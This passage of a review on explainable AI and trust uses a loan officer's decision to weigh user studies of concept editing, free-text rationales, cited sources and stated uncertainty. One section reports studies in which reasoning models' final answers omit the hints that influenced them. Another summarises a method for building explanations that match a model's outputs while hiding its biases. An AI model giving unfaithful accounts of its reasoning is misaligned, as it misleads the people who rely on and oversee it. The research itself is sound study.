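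Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that adjusting concepts helps calibrate trust, because 66% is closer than 82% to the model's accuracy of 70%. That conclusion is too strong, because an agreement rate does not show which of the model's answers the experts followed. The experts also chose when to use the sliders, and may have used them mainly when they already disagreed with the model. Those who used the sliders were right 78.6% of the time, and those who never did were right 78.0% of the time, a negligible difference among so few people.

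The same researchers had 104 people play blackjack with advice from one of two models. The better model chose the best move about 99% of the time, and the worse one about 81%. Like Jacovi and colleagues' test for warranted trust, the experiment varied the quality of the model. Without any explanation, players agreed with 79.8% of the better model's suggestions and 70.4% of the worse model's. When players saw concepts, they agreed with 84.5% and 73.9%. Concepts raised agreement with both models by similar amounts, so the results show little sign that concepts made players more sensitive to quality. Each of these groups had only 13 people.

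In earlier tests, automatically replacing wrong concepts with the true ones raised accuracy. Furby and colleagues also found that when people made the changes, the concepts mostly became more accurate or stayed as accurate as before, but the model's final answers usually did not improve. The formula may give little weight to a concept that a dermatologist considers decisive. Before a bank tells its officers that editing concepts helps, it should therefore check how their edits affect the model's recommendations.

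### Reliability, format and stated trust

A symbolic system may earn trust by being right, whether or not anyone reads its reasoning. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared a classical planning program with GPT-4o, a language model. Both produced step-by-step plans for a robot that had to carry balls between rooms. The classical program, which searches through possible actions, always returned a correct plan. The researchers chose GPT-4o's plans so that half were correct.

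Thirty people saw two plans from a classical planning program and two from a language model. They rated their trust from 1 to 7, learned whether each plan worked, and rated their trust again. By the end, average trust was 6.27 for the classical program and 3.85 for the language model. Trust followed correctness, at least when people could see the result within seconds. The classical program did not explain its search, so the study is evidence that reliability and feedback affect trust, not that readable reasoning does.

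In another condition, the language model's plans came with an explanation of why they succeeded or failed. Trust was not significantly different from trust in the same kind of plan without an explanation, but people judged the plans more accurately, getting 88% right instead of 76%. However, Chen and colleagues wrote the explanations by hand, and each one stated whether the plan was correct. Participants who saw an explanation read it before accepting or rejecting the plan, while the others learned the result only after deciding, so the difference in accuracy mostly reflects whether people had already been told the answer.

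*Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result on trust. In the experiment, 213 people received an AI's suggested settings, such as the egg's mass and starting temperature, for a machine that cooked imaginary eggs. They were asked to adjust the settings until the egg was perfectly soft-boiled. Everyone cooked three eggs without explanations, then three more with a bar chart, a set of rules or a short text. All three formats indicated which settings to change, and the rules and text also gave the range to try.

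With explanations, success rose from 29% of eggs to 54%, and the overall score on a trust questionnaire rose from 58.6 to 61.2. The three explanation formats did not differ significantly in their effects on either measure. The experiment supports letting a bank choose whichever format its officers prefer, but only for stated trust and this particular kind of help. The rules were a post-hoc summary, not the steps the AI followed. The explanations also contained useful hints, so higher trust may have been deserved. Because the eggs without explanations always came first, practice could account for part of the improvement. Nobody received a misleading explanation, so the experiment could not test whether trust fell when it should.

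As of October 2026, no published user study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured whether people's trust in a neuro-symbolic system that reasons with logical rules is calibrated. The studies by Bogani and by Furby come closest. Their models recognise concepts and combine them in a simpler final stage, and the studies report how people responded to right and wrong advice or to better and worse models. Neither study compares people's stated trust with the model's reliability. Claims that neuro-symbolic systems produce well-calibrated trust therefore rest on the systems' design rather than on evidence from users.

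### A readable screen for the loan officer

These findings suggest that the bank can use a rule list or a short formula to make the recommendation, because income, debt and payment history are meaningful inputs and a readable model may lose little accuracy on them. The bank would need a neural network only to read the documents. The screen can link each fact the network extracts to the line of the statement it came from, and show how often such readings have been right. It can also show the rule that decided the case and how often that rule has been right.

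Since most people leave most errors uncorrected, the screen should not depend on officers volunteering corrections. The system can compute which concept would change the recommendation and prompt the officer to check it. In the caterer's case, the total is −0.5. Removing her savings or adding a missed payment would only lower it, while marking her income as regular would turn a refusal into an approval. The screen therefore shows the officer one question, "Is this income regular?", with the statements open at the summer months. Officers will probably check one decisive fact more carefully than they would check six facts.

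Officers can also misuse editing by changing concepts until the model gives the recommendation they want, whether to approve a friend or to finish early. The bank should record every change with the document that supports it, and check whether the loans in those cases are repaid. If loans approved after an edit default more often than other loans with the same score, the officers' edits are making the model's recommendations worse.

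## Explaining the answers of language models

Instead of building a rule list, the bank could give the caterer's whole file to a language model, which would recommend a decision and write its reasons in prose. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment with law-school admission questions, these explanations helped people more than anything else the researchers tried. In other experiments, such explanations have led people to accept wrong answers they would have rejected without help.

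A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. It learns this from human writing and from people's ratings of its output, so its explanations are fluent whether or not its answers are right. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT justify both a right and a wrong answer to each of 12 factual questions. On a seven-point scale, 308 people rated the justifications an average of 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones, so the ratings gave almost no indication of whether an answer was right.

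A language model generates its explanation the same way it generates its answer. Nothing in this process requires the explanation to describe how the model reached the answer.

### Whether written reasoning shows how the model reached its answer

Some models write out a *chain of thought*, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. It looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, and researchers plant hints to test whether it is one. Suppose the model would recommend approving the caterer, but switches to refusal when an officer adds the remark "I think we should refuse her". The remark influenced the model, so a faithful explanation would mention it.

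Turpin and colleagues reported in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that bias in a prompt could distort a model's written reasoning without being mentioned in it. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) that models trained to reason at length before answering also leave out the influence of hints.

Newer work measures the reasoning and the final answer separately. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced a reasoning model:

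| | Final answer mentions the hint | Final answer omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning omits it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The reasoning mentioned the hint in about 88% of cases, but the final answer mentioned it in only a third. An officer who reads only the final answer would miss most of these influences. But the figures come from a keyword search, and a model can mention an officer's remark without stating that the remark changed its recommendation.

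Estimates of faithfulness depend heavily on how it is measured. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that one automatic method classified 82.6% of responses as faithful, while another, which used a language model as the judge, classified 69.7% as faithful. The gap was largest, at 43 percentage points, for hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with the user. The models were also less likely to mention social pressure than hints that involved breaking rules. An officer's stated opinion is a form of social pressure, so the bank should have the model assess each file before the officer adds an opinion.

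Many users assume that written explanations are faithful. When Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, nine treated its responses as at least somewhat faithful accounts of how it reached its answers, especially when it gave sources or numbered steps. Three participants who knew a lot about language models strongly rejected this view. A bank that copied a model's reasons into a refusal letter could make the same mistake, even though European law requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied".

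An unfaithful explanation can still contain a good argument. The officer may not be able to find out why the model recommended refusal, but can check whether the caterer's statements support refusing her. How much the officer can check depends on the design:

| Design | What the officer might read | What the officer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Free-text rationale | "Her income is too irregular to cover the repayments." | Whether the reasons fit together and fit what the officer already knows |
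| Rationale tied to evidence | "Deposits were £900 in January and £4,100 in July (statement, pages 2 and 8)." | Whether those pages show these figures, and whether the figures support refusal |
| Cited sources | "Refuse. Sources: bank statements, tax return." | Whether the documents support refusal, after finding the relevant parts |
| Stated uncertainty | "Probably refuse, but the summer income is unclear." | Whether such wording has accompanied errors in the past, and whether the stated doubt is real |

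### Free-text rationales

The best-known evidence on free-text rationales comes from *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023). In this study, 80 online workers, in five groups of 16, each judged whether 20 claims were true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles, aiming to make them hard to verify. The explanations came from GPT-3.5, which judged about 78% of the claims correctly.

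| Help with each claim | Accuracy where the model's explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% | 10 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 33 |
| Model's explanation | 87% | 35% | 22 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 30 |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% | 29 |

The gap again compares how much right and wrong advice people followed. For groups that did not see the model's verdict, it shows how often their answers matched it. On the claims the model got wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help. Several said the explanation looked convincing, or that they trusted it because they knew nothing about the topic.

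This problem does not show up in overall accuracy. People with explanations were right 74% of the time and took about one minute per claim, while people with passages were right 73% of the time and took two and a half minutes.

If people behaved as they did in this experiment, they would make more correct decisions with explanations than with passages whenever the model was right more than about 70% of the time. With a model that was right 95% of the time, they would decide correctly about 84% of the time with explanations and 78% with passages. But of the model's 50 errors in every 1,000 answers, they would accept about 33 with explanations and 23 with passages. A bank that mainly wants to avoid rare, expensive mistakes might still prefer passages.

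When people did reject a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. For example, GPT-3.5 called it false that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then stated that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx.

Kim and colleagues found similar contradictions in three of their 12 explanations for wrong answers. People could have rejected the answers with contradictory explanations by reading carefully, but they agreed with 69.7% of them, compared with 83.3% of the wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. The contradictions occurred naturally in only three questions, so some of the difference may come from the questions themselves. Software that highlighted conflicting statements might help, but a consistent explanation can still be wrong.

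More capable models have not clearly solved the problem. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports an experiment in which 240 people each judged whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1. The researchers chose the cars so that 75% of the advice was right. Explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6% (p = 0.007) but did not help people reject wrong advice. The explanations gave only reasons supporting the model's verdict. Even the best-performing group was right only 66.9% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI.

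### Reasoning traces and arguments for both sides

A full chain of thought gives readers more to examine than a short justification. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared the two using difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants had finished high school but mostly could not have solved the problems themselves. Each judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. There were 25 people in each of five groups. The paper's accuracy figures imply these acceptance rates:

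| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 8 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 12 |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 21 |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 17 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only arguments for and against an answer improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures don't support this. People who saw the full reasoning accepted both right and wrong answers more often than people who saw arguments for and against. The gap between the two acceptance rates was the same in both groups, as was overall accuracy (60.4%). They also claim that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments increased "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, but false trust was highest (47.3%)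 among people who saw no explanation.

The experiment is probably too small to rank these designs. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so each acceptance rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Participants rated the full reasoning and its summary as the least helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer, although these formats most resemble a record of that process.

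Si and colleagues' experiment supports showing both sides somewhat more strongly. Arguments for and against each claim raised accuracy from 35% to 56% where the ordinary explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where the explanation was right. However, a model can invent support for the wrong side. For the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins, the supporting argument repeated the error and the opposing one correctly gave his rank as fifth. Some readers believed the supporting argument.

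Sometimes the model failed to argue for its assigned side, and both arguments reached the same conclusion. This useful clue made up about 27% of the reasons people gave for their judgements. Newer models may argue for the wrong side more skilfully, which would remove the clue, so a bank that wanted arguments on both sides would have to test them again whenever it changed the model. It could also reduce the loss of time and accuracy by showing the opposing argument only to officers whose trust was high, as Srinivasan and Thomason did.

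### Rationales tied to evidence

When an explanation points to specific evidence, the reader can check something outside the model's own prose. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied such explanations at two quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players in nine teams. In the part of each game where players could confer, a team first agreed on an answer. It then saw answers from two AI systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer. Over 1,440 decisions, accuracy rose from 42.8% for the first answers to 81.7% for the final ones. At least one system was right on only 77.6% of the questions, so the teams were not just copying the systems.

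Gor and colleagues report that explanations citing specific clues from the question helped teams abandon wrong answers "12% more often". This could mean a rise of 12 percentage points or a relative rise of 12%. From the average switching rate of 68%, the rate would rise to 80% in the first case and about 76% in the second.

The figure describes a correlation, because the researchers did not assign explanations with and without evidence at random. They point out that a system may write better explanations on easier questions. When teams changed an answer, they cited explanations as the reason in only 4.4% of cases, and agreement with an AI's answer in 54.8%.

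In the same study, the researchers measured 57 features of the explanations and tested how well each one predicted whether the answer was right and whether the team would choose it. The best predictors of a right answer included a language model's ratings of how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question and how coherent its reasoning was. But teams tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or repeated words from the question. Only one feature, whether the explanation rested on evidence, was among the six best predictors of both. A quotation therefore helps only if it supports the conclusion, and the bank should check this on a sample of explanations before officers rely on them.

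*Show me the evidence* tested written explanations when everyone could also read the evidence. In the experiment, 208 people saw eight claims each, with an AI's verdict, its certainty and two documents that they could open on the same screen. They chose either to use the verdict or to do more research. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw neither:

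| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37 |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 37 |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39 |

Explanations made no significant difference to how often people used the AI's verdicts, whether the verdicts were right or wrong. People in all three groups said they relied on the documents more than on the AI's verdict or certainty, which may be why the explanations did less harm than in Si and colleagues' experiment. Participants could also easily avoid a mistake by choosing to do more research, because they did not actually have to do any. A loan officer with a queue of applicants would have to spend time on that research.

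The explanations did make participants less likely to open every document: 55% to 57% of those who had an explanation did so, compared with 83% of those who had none. The documents had no information about who wrote them, and some participants took statistics in them as a sign of a respectable source. Showing people evidence encourages them to check, but does not ensure that they check the right thing.

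The 0.425 correlation mentioned earlier, between stated trust and following advice, comes from this experiment, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints as a chapter. People who trusted the AI more also said they used its explanations more (r = 0.26) and the evidence less (r = −0.29). High trust may have led people to check the evidence less, or checking it may have given them reasons to doubt the AI.

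The paper also reports negative correlations between trust and following advice within each of the three groups, from −0.17 to −0.35. These fit with the positive overall correlation only if the groups differed greatly in average trust and reliance, and the paper found no such differences. One set of figures probably has the wrong sign. The positive correlation agrees with the paper's regression, but designers should not give its exact size much weight.

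### Cited sources

Many language models now search for documents before they answer and list links to them. Kim and colleagues tested the effect of such links in the main part of their study. The 308 participants answered eight difficult questions each with the help of a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers varied whether its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither:

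| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |

The gaps are small or negative because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often sounded more plausible than its right ones. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, and the difference between these effects was statistically significant (p = 0.002). Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%.

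Explanations also made people less curious. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 65.3% of participants wrote a question they would like to ask next. When it added an explanation, only 27.6% did. The explanation made the answer feel complete, although another question would have been most useful when the answer was wrong.

Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a link to a source, and people clicked in only about a quarter of the cases where links were available. When the model's answer was wrong, those who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not, but the people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. Even they accepted most of the wrong answers, although the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

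Links can also increase trust in an answer when people don't read them. Some participants said that the presence of links made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had rejected answers because there were no links. Invented or irrelevant sources could therefore also increase trust. *Trust Me on This* (2026), a study of answers that a language model had based on retrieved documents, similarly found that people's trust did not always match the answers' quality. This is another reason for the bank to open the relevant document at the right line instead of linking to it.

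### Stated uncertainty

A language model can also express doubt in words, for example by starting with "I'm not sure, but". *Show me the evidence* cites earlier research in which such phrases reduced over-reliance. According to *PaperTrail*'s (2026) summary of other experiments, highlighting uncertain words or withholding direct answers also reduced over-reliance, but often took more time and did not reliably improve appropriate reliance. General caution can explain both results, because people who doubt everything accept less advice, whether it is right or wrong.

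Doubtful wording helps only if it appears more often with wrong advice than with right advice. Suppose the bank's model is right 80% of the time, and doubtful wording appears in 50% of its wrong recommendations and 10% of its right ones. Over 1,000 applications, that wording would appear in 100 wrong recommendations and 80 right ones, so recommendations with it would be right only 44% of the time, compared with 88% for those without it. Palod and colleagues cite earlier work in which the confidence that models expressed in words was often too high, especially on specialised subjects. The bank therefore has to test doubtful wording against past outcomes, just as it would test a numerical confidence score.

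People respond to an AI's certainty even when it is uninformative. In *Show me the evidence*, the AI was wrong as often when its certainty was high as when it was low, but participants used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of the low-certainty ones. Explanations of the uncertainty, which listed passages that agreed or conflicted with the claim, did not clearly help. One participant found some of these explanations "very contradictory".

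Agreement between several AI outputs can suggest certainty without stating it. In the used-car experiment, GPT-5.1 judged each car from its photos, from its specifications and from both together. Some participants saw all three judgments, and others saw only the combined one. Showing all three raised acceptance of right advice from 69.8% to 74.7% but lowered rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. The effect came from cars on which the photo and specification judgments agreed. Participants took agreement as a sign that the advice was right, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the combined advice was 75% accurate whether or not the other two judgments agreed.

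Agreement between outputs can be good evidence that a recommendation is right if the outputs tend to make different mistakes, but it is weak evidence when one model reads the same misleading bank statement three times. Before the bank shows officers whether the outputs agree, it should compare how often the recommendation was right when they agreed and when they differed.

### Rewriting an answer so that a reader can verify it

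One of Theta's wrong answers shows how a designer can combine these findings. Asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, Theta answered yes. Its explanation then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. These figures contradict the answer, but readers had to do the division themselves to notice.

A version that is easier to verify would put the test first and the verdict last:

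| Part of the answer | Rewritten text | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| Test | The answer is yes only if Brazil's population is more than 66.7% of South America's. | Check that this is what the question asks |
| First fact | Brazil has about 213 million people. | Read the figure in a population table, open at Brazil's row |
| Second fact | South America has about 430 million people. | Read the total in the same table |
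| Calculation | 213 ÷ 430 = 49.5% | Repeat it on a calculator |
| Verdict | No. 49.5% is less than 66.7%. | Compare the two numbers |
| Uncertainty | Another estimate puts the continent at 440 million, which gives 48%. The answer would change only if Brazil had more than about 287 million people. | Judge whether the figures could be that far wrong |

The rewrite removes the general remarks about Brazil's size, which made the answer sound informed without helping anyone check it. Each fact now has a source the reader can look up, and the doubt is about a particular number. Software should do the division and compare the result with the verdict before anyone sees the answer, which would have exposed the error in this case. The reader still has to check the two populations, because a correct calculation looks just as convincing when the figures are wrong.

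Only part of a loan recommendation can take this form. For the caterer, the model could link each deposit to a line in her bank statements, and ordinary software could add up the deposits and calculate the share of her income that repayments would take. The officer can check this in a few minutes. But no document shows whether she will repay, so the screen should separate this prediction from the facts and give it a probability, using a method whose accuracy the bank has tested on past loans.

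## Testing whether trust follows the quality of the explanation

Officers may like a screen that links each of the caterer's deposits to her bank statements, and may say they trust the model more because of it. Neither would show that they trust it as far as it deserves. Research on explanations and trust contains evidence for three separate claims, and it is easy to use evidence for one to support another:

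- Explanations raise trust.
- Better explanations raise trust more than worse ones.
- Explanations make trust match reliability.

Suppose the bank tries two kinds of explanation, each with a good version of the model and a weak one. Officers estimate how many of the next 100 recommendations will be right:

| | Good model (80 right) | Weak model (60 right) | Average estimate | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
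| No explanation | 72 | 70 | 71 | 9 |
| Bar chart | 82 | 80 | 81 | 11 |
| Links to documents | 78 | 63 | 70.5 | 2.5 |

The bar chart raises average trust by 10 points and makes officers' estimates slightly less accurate. The links to documents barely change average trust, but they bring officers' estimates close to the truth for both models. A researcher who measured only average trust would recommend the bar chart.

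### Whether explanations raise trust

In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined the results of 90 studies, selected from 1,305 search results, and found an overall correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust. Differences in explainability therefore account for only about 4% of the variation in trust.

The results also varied considerably between studies. Atf and Lewis report an I² of 78%, meaning about 78% of the variation in results reflects real differences between the studies and the rest is chance. Given their figures, the true correlation in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to nearly 0.4.

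This is evidence only about the level of trust, because the calculation doesn't include how reliable the systems were. If every officer who saw an explanation added ten points to their estimate of the model's accuracy, explanations would correlate equally with trust at a bank whose model was right 95% of the time and at one whose model was right 55% of the time. The extra trust might be deserved at the first bank, but it would be dangerous at the second.

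The paper gives its main correlation as 0.196 in one place and 0.194 in another, with different test statistics. The abstract calls the correlation "moderate", while the results section calls it "weak", which is correct on the paper's scale. Atf and Lewis write that they excluded qualitative studies that reported no statistics, but they also count 30 of the 90 studies as measuring trust with methods such as interviews and observation, and they do not explain how these studies produced correlations. The relationship is probably weak and positive, but the exact figure is less certain than its narrow margin of error suggests.

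The measured link between explanations and trust also depends on whether researchers give people explanations or ask them how explainable a system seems. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, did both. They had 200 people judge car prices with an AI's help, and gave about half of them explanations. People's ratings of the AI's transparency correlated at 0.77 with their trust in its competence. Receiving explanations correlated at only 0.10 with that trust, which could be due to chance. Someone who likes a system may rate it highly on every question, so a questionnaire can make explanations seem more powerful than they are. Atf and Lewis do not report separate results for the two kinds of study.

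People may also trust a system for reasons unrelated to its explanations. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna that built a tool to show residents their carbon footprints. Residents appreciated the detailed account of the calculations, but trusted the tool mainly because they believed researchers had made it, not a profit-seeking company.

### Whether better explanations raise trust more

A better explanation should lower trust when it reveals bad reasoning. Researchers therefore need to vary the quality of explanations and measure how trust changes.

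The most extreme test compares real explanations with ones that contain no information. Psychologists have found that people are more likely to agree to a request that comes with a reason, even an empty one. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, looked for the same effect in software that recommends food. They divided 30 people into groups that saw no explanation, an empty one or a real one. Empty and real explanations produced similar levels of trust, but with only about ten people per group, the experiment could have missed a considerable difference.

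Other experiments suggest that people do respond to what an explanation contains. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed people a system that classified images and explained each answer. When the explanations made little sense to them, people underestimated the system's accuracy, regardless of how accurate it was. They were judging the system by how plausible its explanations seemed, which would mislead them about a model that was usually right for reasons people find strange.

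*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) tested three levels of model accuracy and three levels of explanation faithfulness. The model's accuracy affected trust the most. When the model was right 76% of the time, unfaithful explanations lowered trust and faithful ones left it unchanged. The researchers concluded that their very short explanations could harm trust but not improve it. They suggested that people feel deceived when an explanation conflicts with their own idea of how the system works.

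### Experts and novices judge explanations differently

Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, tested how knowledge of a subject changes people's reactions to explanations. They recruited 22 computer science students and 22 doctors for three tasks:

- Telling male monarch butterflies from female ones. The researchers taught the students the difference but not the doctors, so the students were the experts.
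- Telling monarch butterflies from viceroys, a similar species. They taught both groups.
- Telling pneumonia from a collapsed lung in chest x-rays. They taught neither group, but the doctors already knew the difference.

Participants imagined that an organisation had hired them to recommend or reject AI models. In each task they classified four images themselves, and after each one they saw an explanation of a model's answer. The explanation highlighted part of the image and gave a faithfulness score between 0 and 1. The score was supposed to show how often the explanation and the model would agree about slightly altered versions of the image. Participants then rated the model from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). The researchers told them that each image came from a different model and that every model was 97% accurate.

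Han and colleagues used fictional models. They drew the highlights and made up the scores themselves so that they could pair a plausible or implausible highlight with a very high score, such as 0.95, or a very low one, such as 0.05. The table shows how much each change raised the average rating. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

| | Plausible highlight, when the score is high | Plausible highlight, when the score is low | High score, when the highlight is plausible | High score, when the highlight is implausible |
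|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butterfly sex: novices (doctors) | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80* |
| Butterfly sex: experts (students) | 1.50* | 1.05* | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| X-rays: novices (students) | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| X-rays: experts (doctors) | 1.81* | 1.11* | 0.82 | 0.11 |

Experts relied mostly on how plausible the explanation looked. Both groups did the same in the task for which they both had training, where a plausible highlight raised ratings by 0.95 to 1.63 and a high faithfulness score made almost no difference. One doctor wrote that the highlighted area mattered more "than any F value stats", referring to the faithfulness score.

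The evidence about laypeople is weaker than the abstract suggests. Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness, but only one of the four relevant comparisons was significant, and neither of the two x-ray comparisons was. The paper also misprints its significance threshold as 0.0001. The correct value, 0.05 divided by 36 tests, is 0.0014, and the paper's asterisks follow that threshold.

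Novices could respond to faithfulness only because the screen showed a faithfulness score and the researchers had explained it. Ordinary AI systems rarely show such a score, so the experiment does not suggest that a refused applicant could tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one by reading it.

Part of the experts' behaviour, which Han and colleagues describe as a bias, was reasonable. If a faithful explanation highlights the wrong part of an x-ray, the model is using bad evidence and a doctor should trust it less. The experts' mistake was to react in the same way when the score was very low, because such an explanation shows almost nothing about the model and its plausibility should not matter. Plausible highlights still raised their ratings by 0.95 to 1.47 points when the score was low, which was 61% to 90% as much as when it was high.

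Loan officers are experts in this sense, and would probably react to an unfaithful bar chart much as these doctors did. The bank's developers should therefore test explanations for faithfulness and remove those that fail, instead of showing officers a score and expecting them to take it into account.

### When a high score hides a bad reason

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) point out in *How do I fool you?* that an explanation can score high for faithfulness because it closely matches a model's outputs, without revealing the model's biases. They developed a way to generate such explanations and showed in a study with domain experts that these could mislead people into trusting a problematic model.

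Suppose the bank's model refuses everyone from one postcode, where 200 of 1,000 applicants live, and nobody else. Of those 200, 190 have been at their address for less than two years, and so have 10 of the other applicants. The explanation "the model refuses people with less than two years at their address" is then wrong about only 20 applicants. It matches the model 98% of the time without mentioning postcodes, and an officer may well find it sensible. A developer could reveal that the model uses postcodes by changing only the postcode on a few applications and running the model again.

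An explanation can also be wrong about the subject itself, even when the advice is right. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, cite a study of news checking in which 25% of GPT-4's explanations gave incorrect reasons for correct labels. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) summarises two experiments on the effects of wrong explanations. In the first, by Morrison and colleagues (2024), people identified birds with an AI's help, and some of the explanations deliberately did not fit the bird. These explanations made people less accurate, especially non-experts. In the second, people identified architectural styles, and wrong explanations reduced their accuracy both with the AI and when they later worked without it. A trainee loan officer could likewise learn bad rules from wrong explanations of good recommendations.

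Researchers have also scored explanation methods automatically and compared the scores with how well people understood the AI. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* reports that on some datasets, people understood the AI less well with the more correct explanations, possibly because those explanations were more complicated.

Together, these experiments suggest that trust follows the parts of an explanation's quality that users can see. Users react when an explanation conflicts with their own knowledge or carries a low score, but they cannot tell when a plausible explanation misrepresents the model.

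### Whether explanations make trust match reliability

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020) compared people who decided alone, with an AI's prediction, or with a prediction and an explanation. Predictions tended to make people more accurate. People could tell right predictions from wrong ones to some extent, but explanations did not significantly improve that ability. Haag's later meta-analysis also found that adding explanations to AI advice raised accuracy very little on average.

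An explanation can reveal little about a model's random errors, so a model that is wrong for a consistent bad reason makes a fairer test. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) used such a model with clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. *An Exploratory Study*, a paper about AI and urological images, notes that Jabbour and colleagues purposely biased their AI on factors such as age and obesity. Afroogh and colleagues report that 457 clinicians took part and that the biased AI with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations did not help the clinicians recognise the bias.

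The clinicians' 9.1-point drop shows that professionals can see explanations of a biased model and still lose a lot of accuracy. The drop combines the harm from the biased advice with any effect of the explanations, so it does not show that the explanations made the clinicians' decisions worse. The same drop at the bank would mean 91 more wrong decisions per 1,000 applications.

### An error that users could have found

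In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) gave people explanations that contained a visible clue to each error. The 218 participants read six CVs and rated how well each applicant suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk. An algorithm first showed its own rating, from 0% to 100%. Three of its ratings were accurate and three were 40% too low. The "true" ratings came from a pilot study with six graduate students of industrial psychology.

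Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five facts, such as the applicant's final grade and English skills, had influenced the rating. When the rating was too low, the bars were too low as well. For example, one chart showed an applicant's grade as a strong negative influence, although the CV showed that the grade was above average. Participants could have caught the mistake by comparing the chart with the CV.

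Participants noticed that something was wrong. Their own ratings differed from the algorithm's by an average of 26.9 points when it was inaccurate and 14.7 when it was accurate. But people who saw the charts stayed closer to the inaccurate ratings than people who did not. The charts made no significant difference when the algorithm's ratings were accurate.

Questionnaires alone would not have revealed this harm. People's stated trust and how competent they thought the system was were almost unrelated to the charts. The charts did make people feel they understood the algorithm better (3.04 versus 2.58 on a five-point scale), but did not help them find its errors.

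The effect on people's ratings was small. Whether someone saw the charts accounted for about 3% of the variation in how far they moved from the inaccurate ratings. The effect also came from an exploratory analysis, and the researchers had expected explanations to help. The paper reports a p-value below 0.001 for the key result, but its other figures imply about 0.007. The result is still significant, but it needs to be confirmed by another experiment.

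Hunsicker and colleagues also looked at what helped people notice errors. When a rating was inaccurate, people were more likely to say that it was not what they had expected, and those who said so trusted the algorithm less. This suggests that people catch errors by comparing the output with their own reading of the evidence. The link between expectations and trust may be partly artificial, because participants answered one question about each after every CV, and a general dislike of a rating could have affected both answers. Still, the finding supports giving loan officers time to read the file, whatever explanation the screen shows.

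### How an explanation can both help and harm

Matschak and colleagues investigated why explanations sometimes lead people to follow wrong advice. Participants in their car-price experiment judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. They never learned the right answers. The AI was normally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered the data so that it was wrong half the time. One group of 102 people also saw bar charts made with SHAP, and the other 98 did not.

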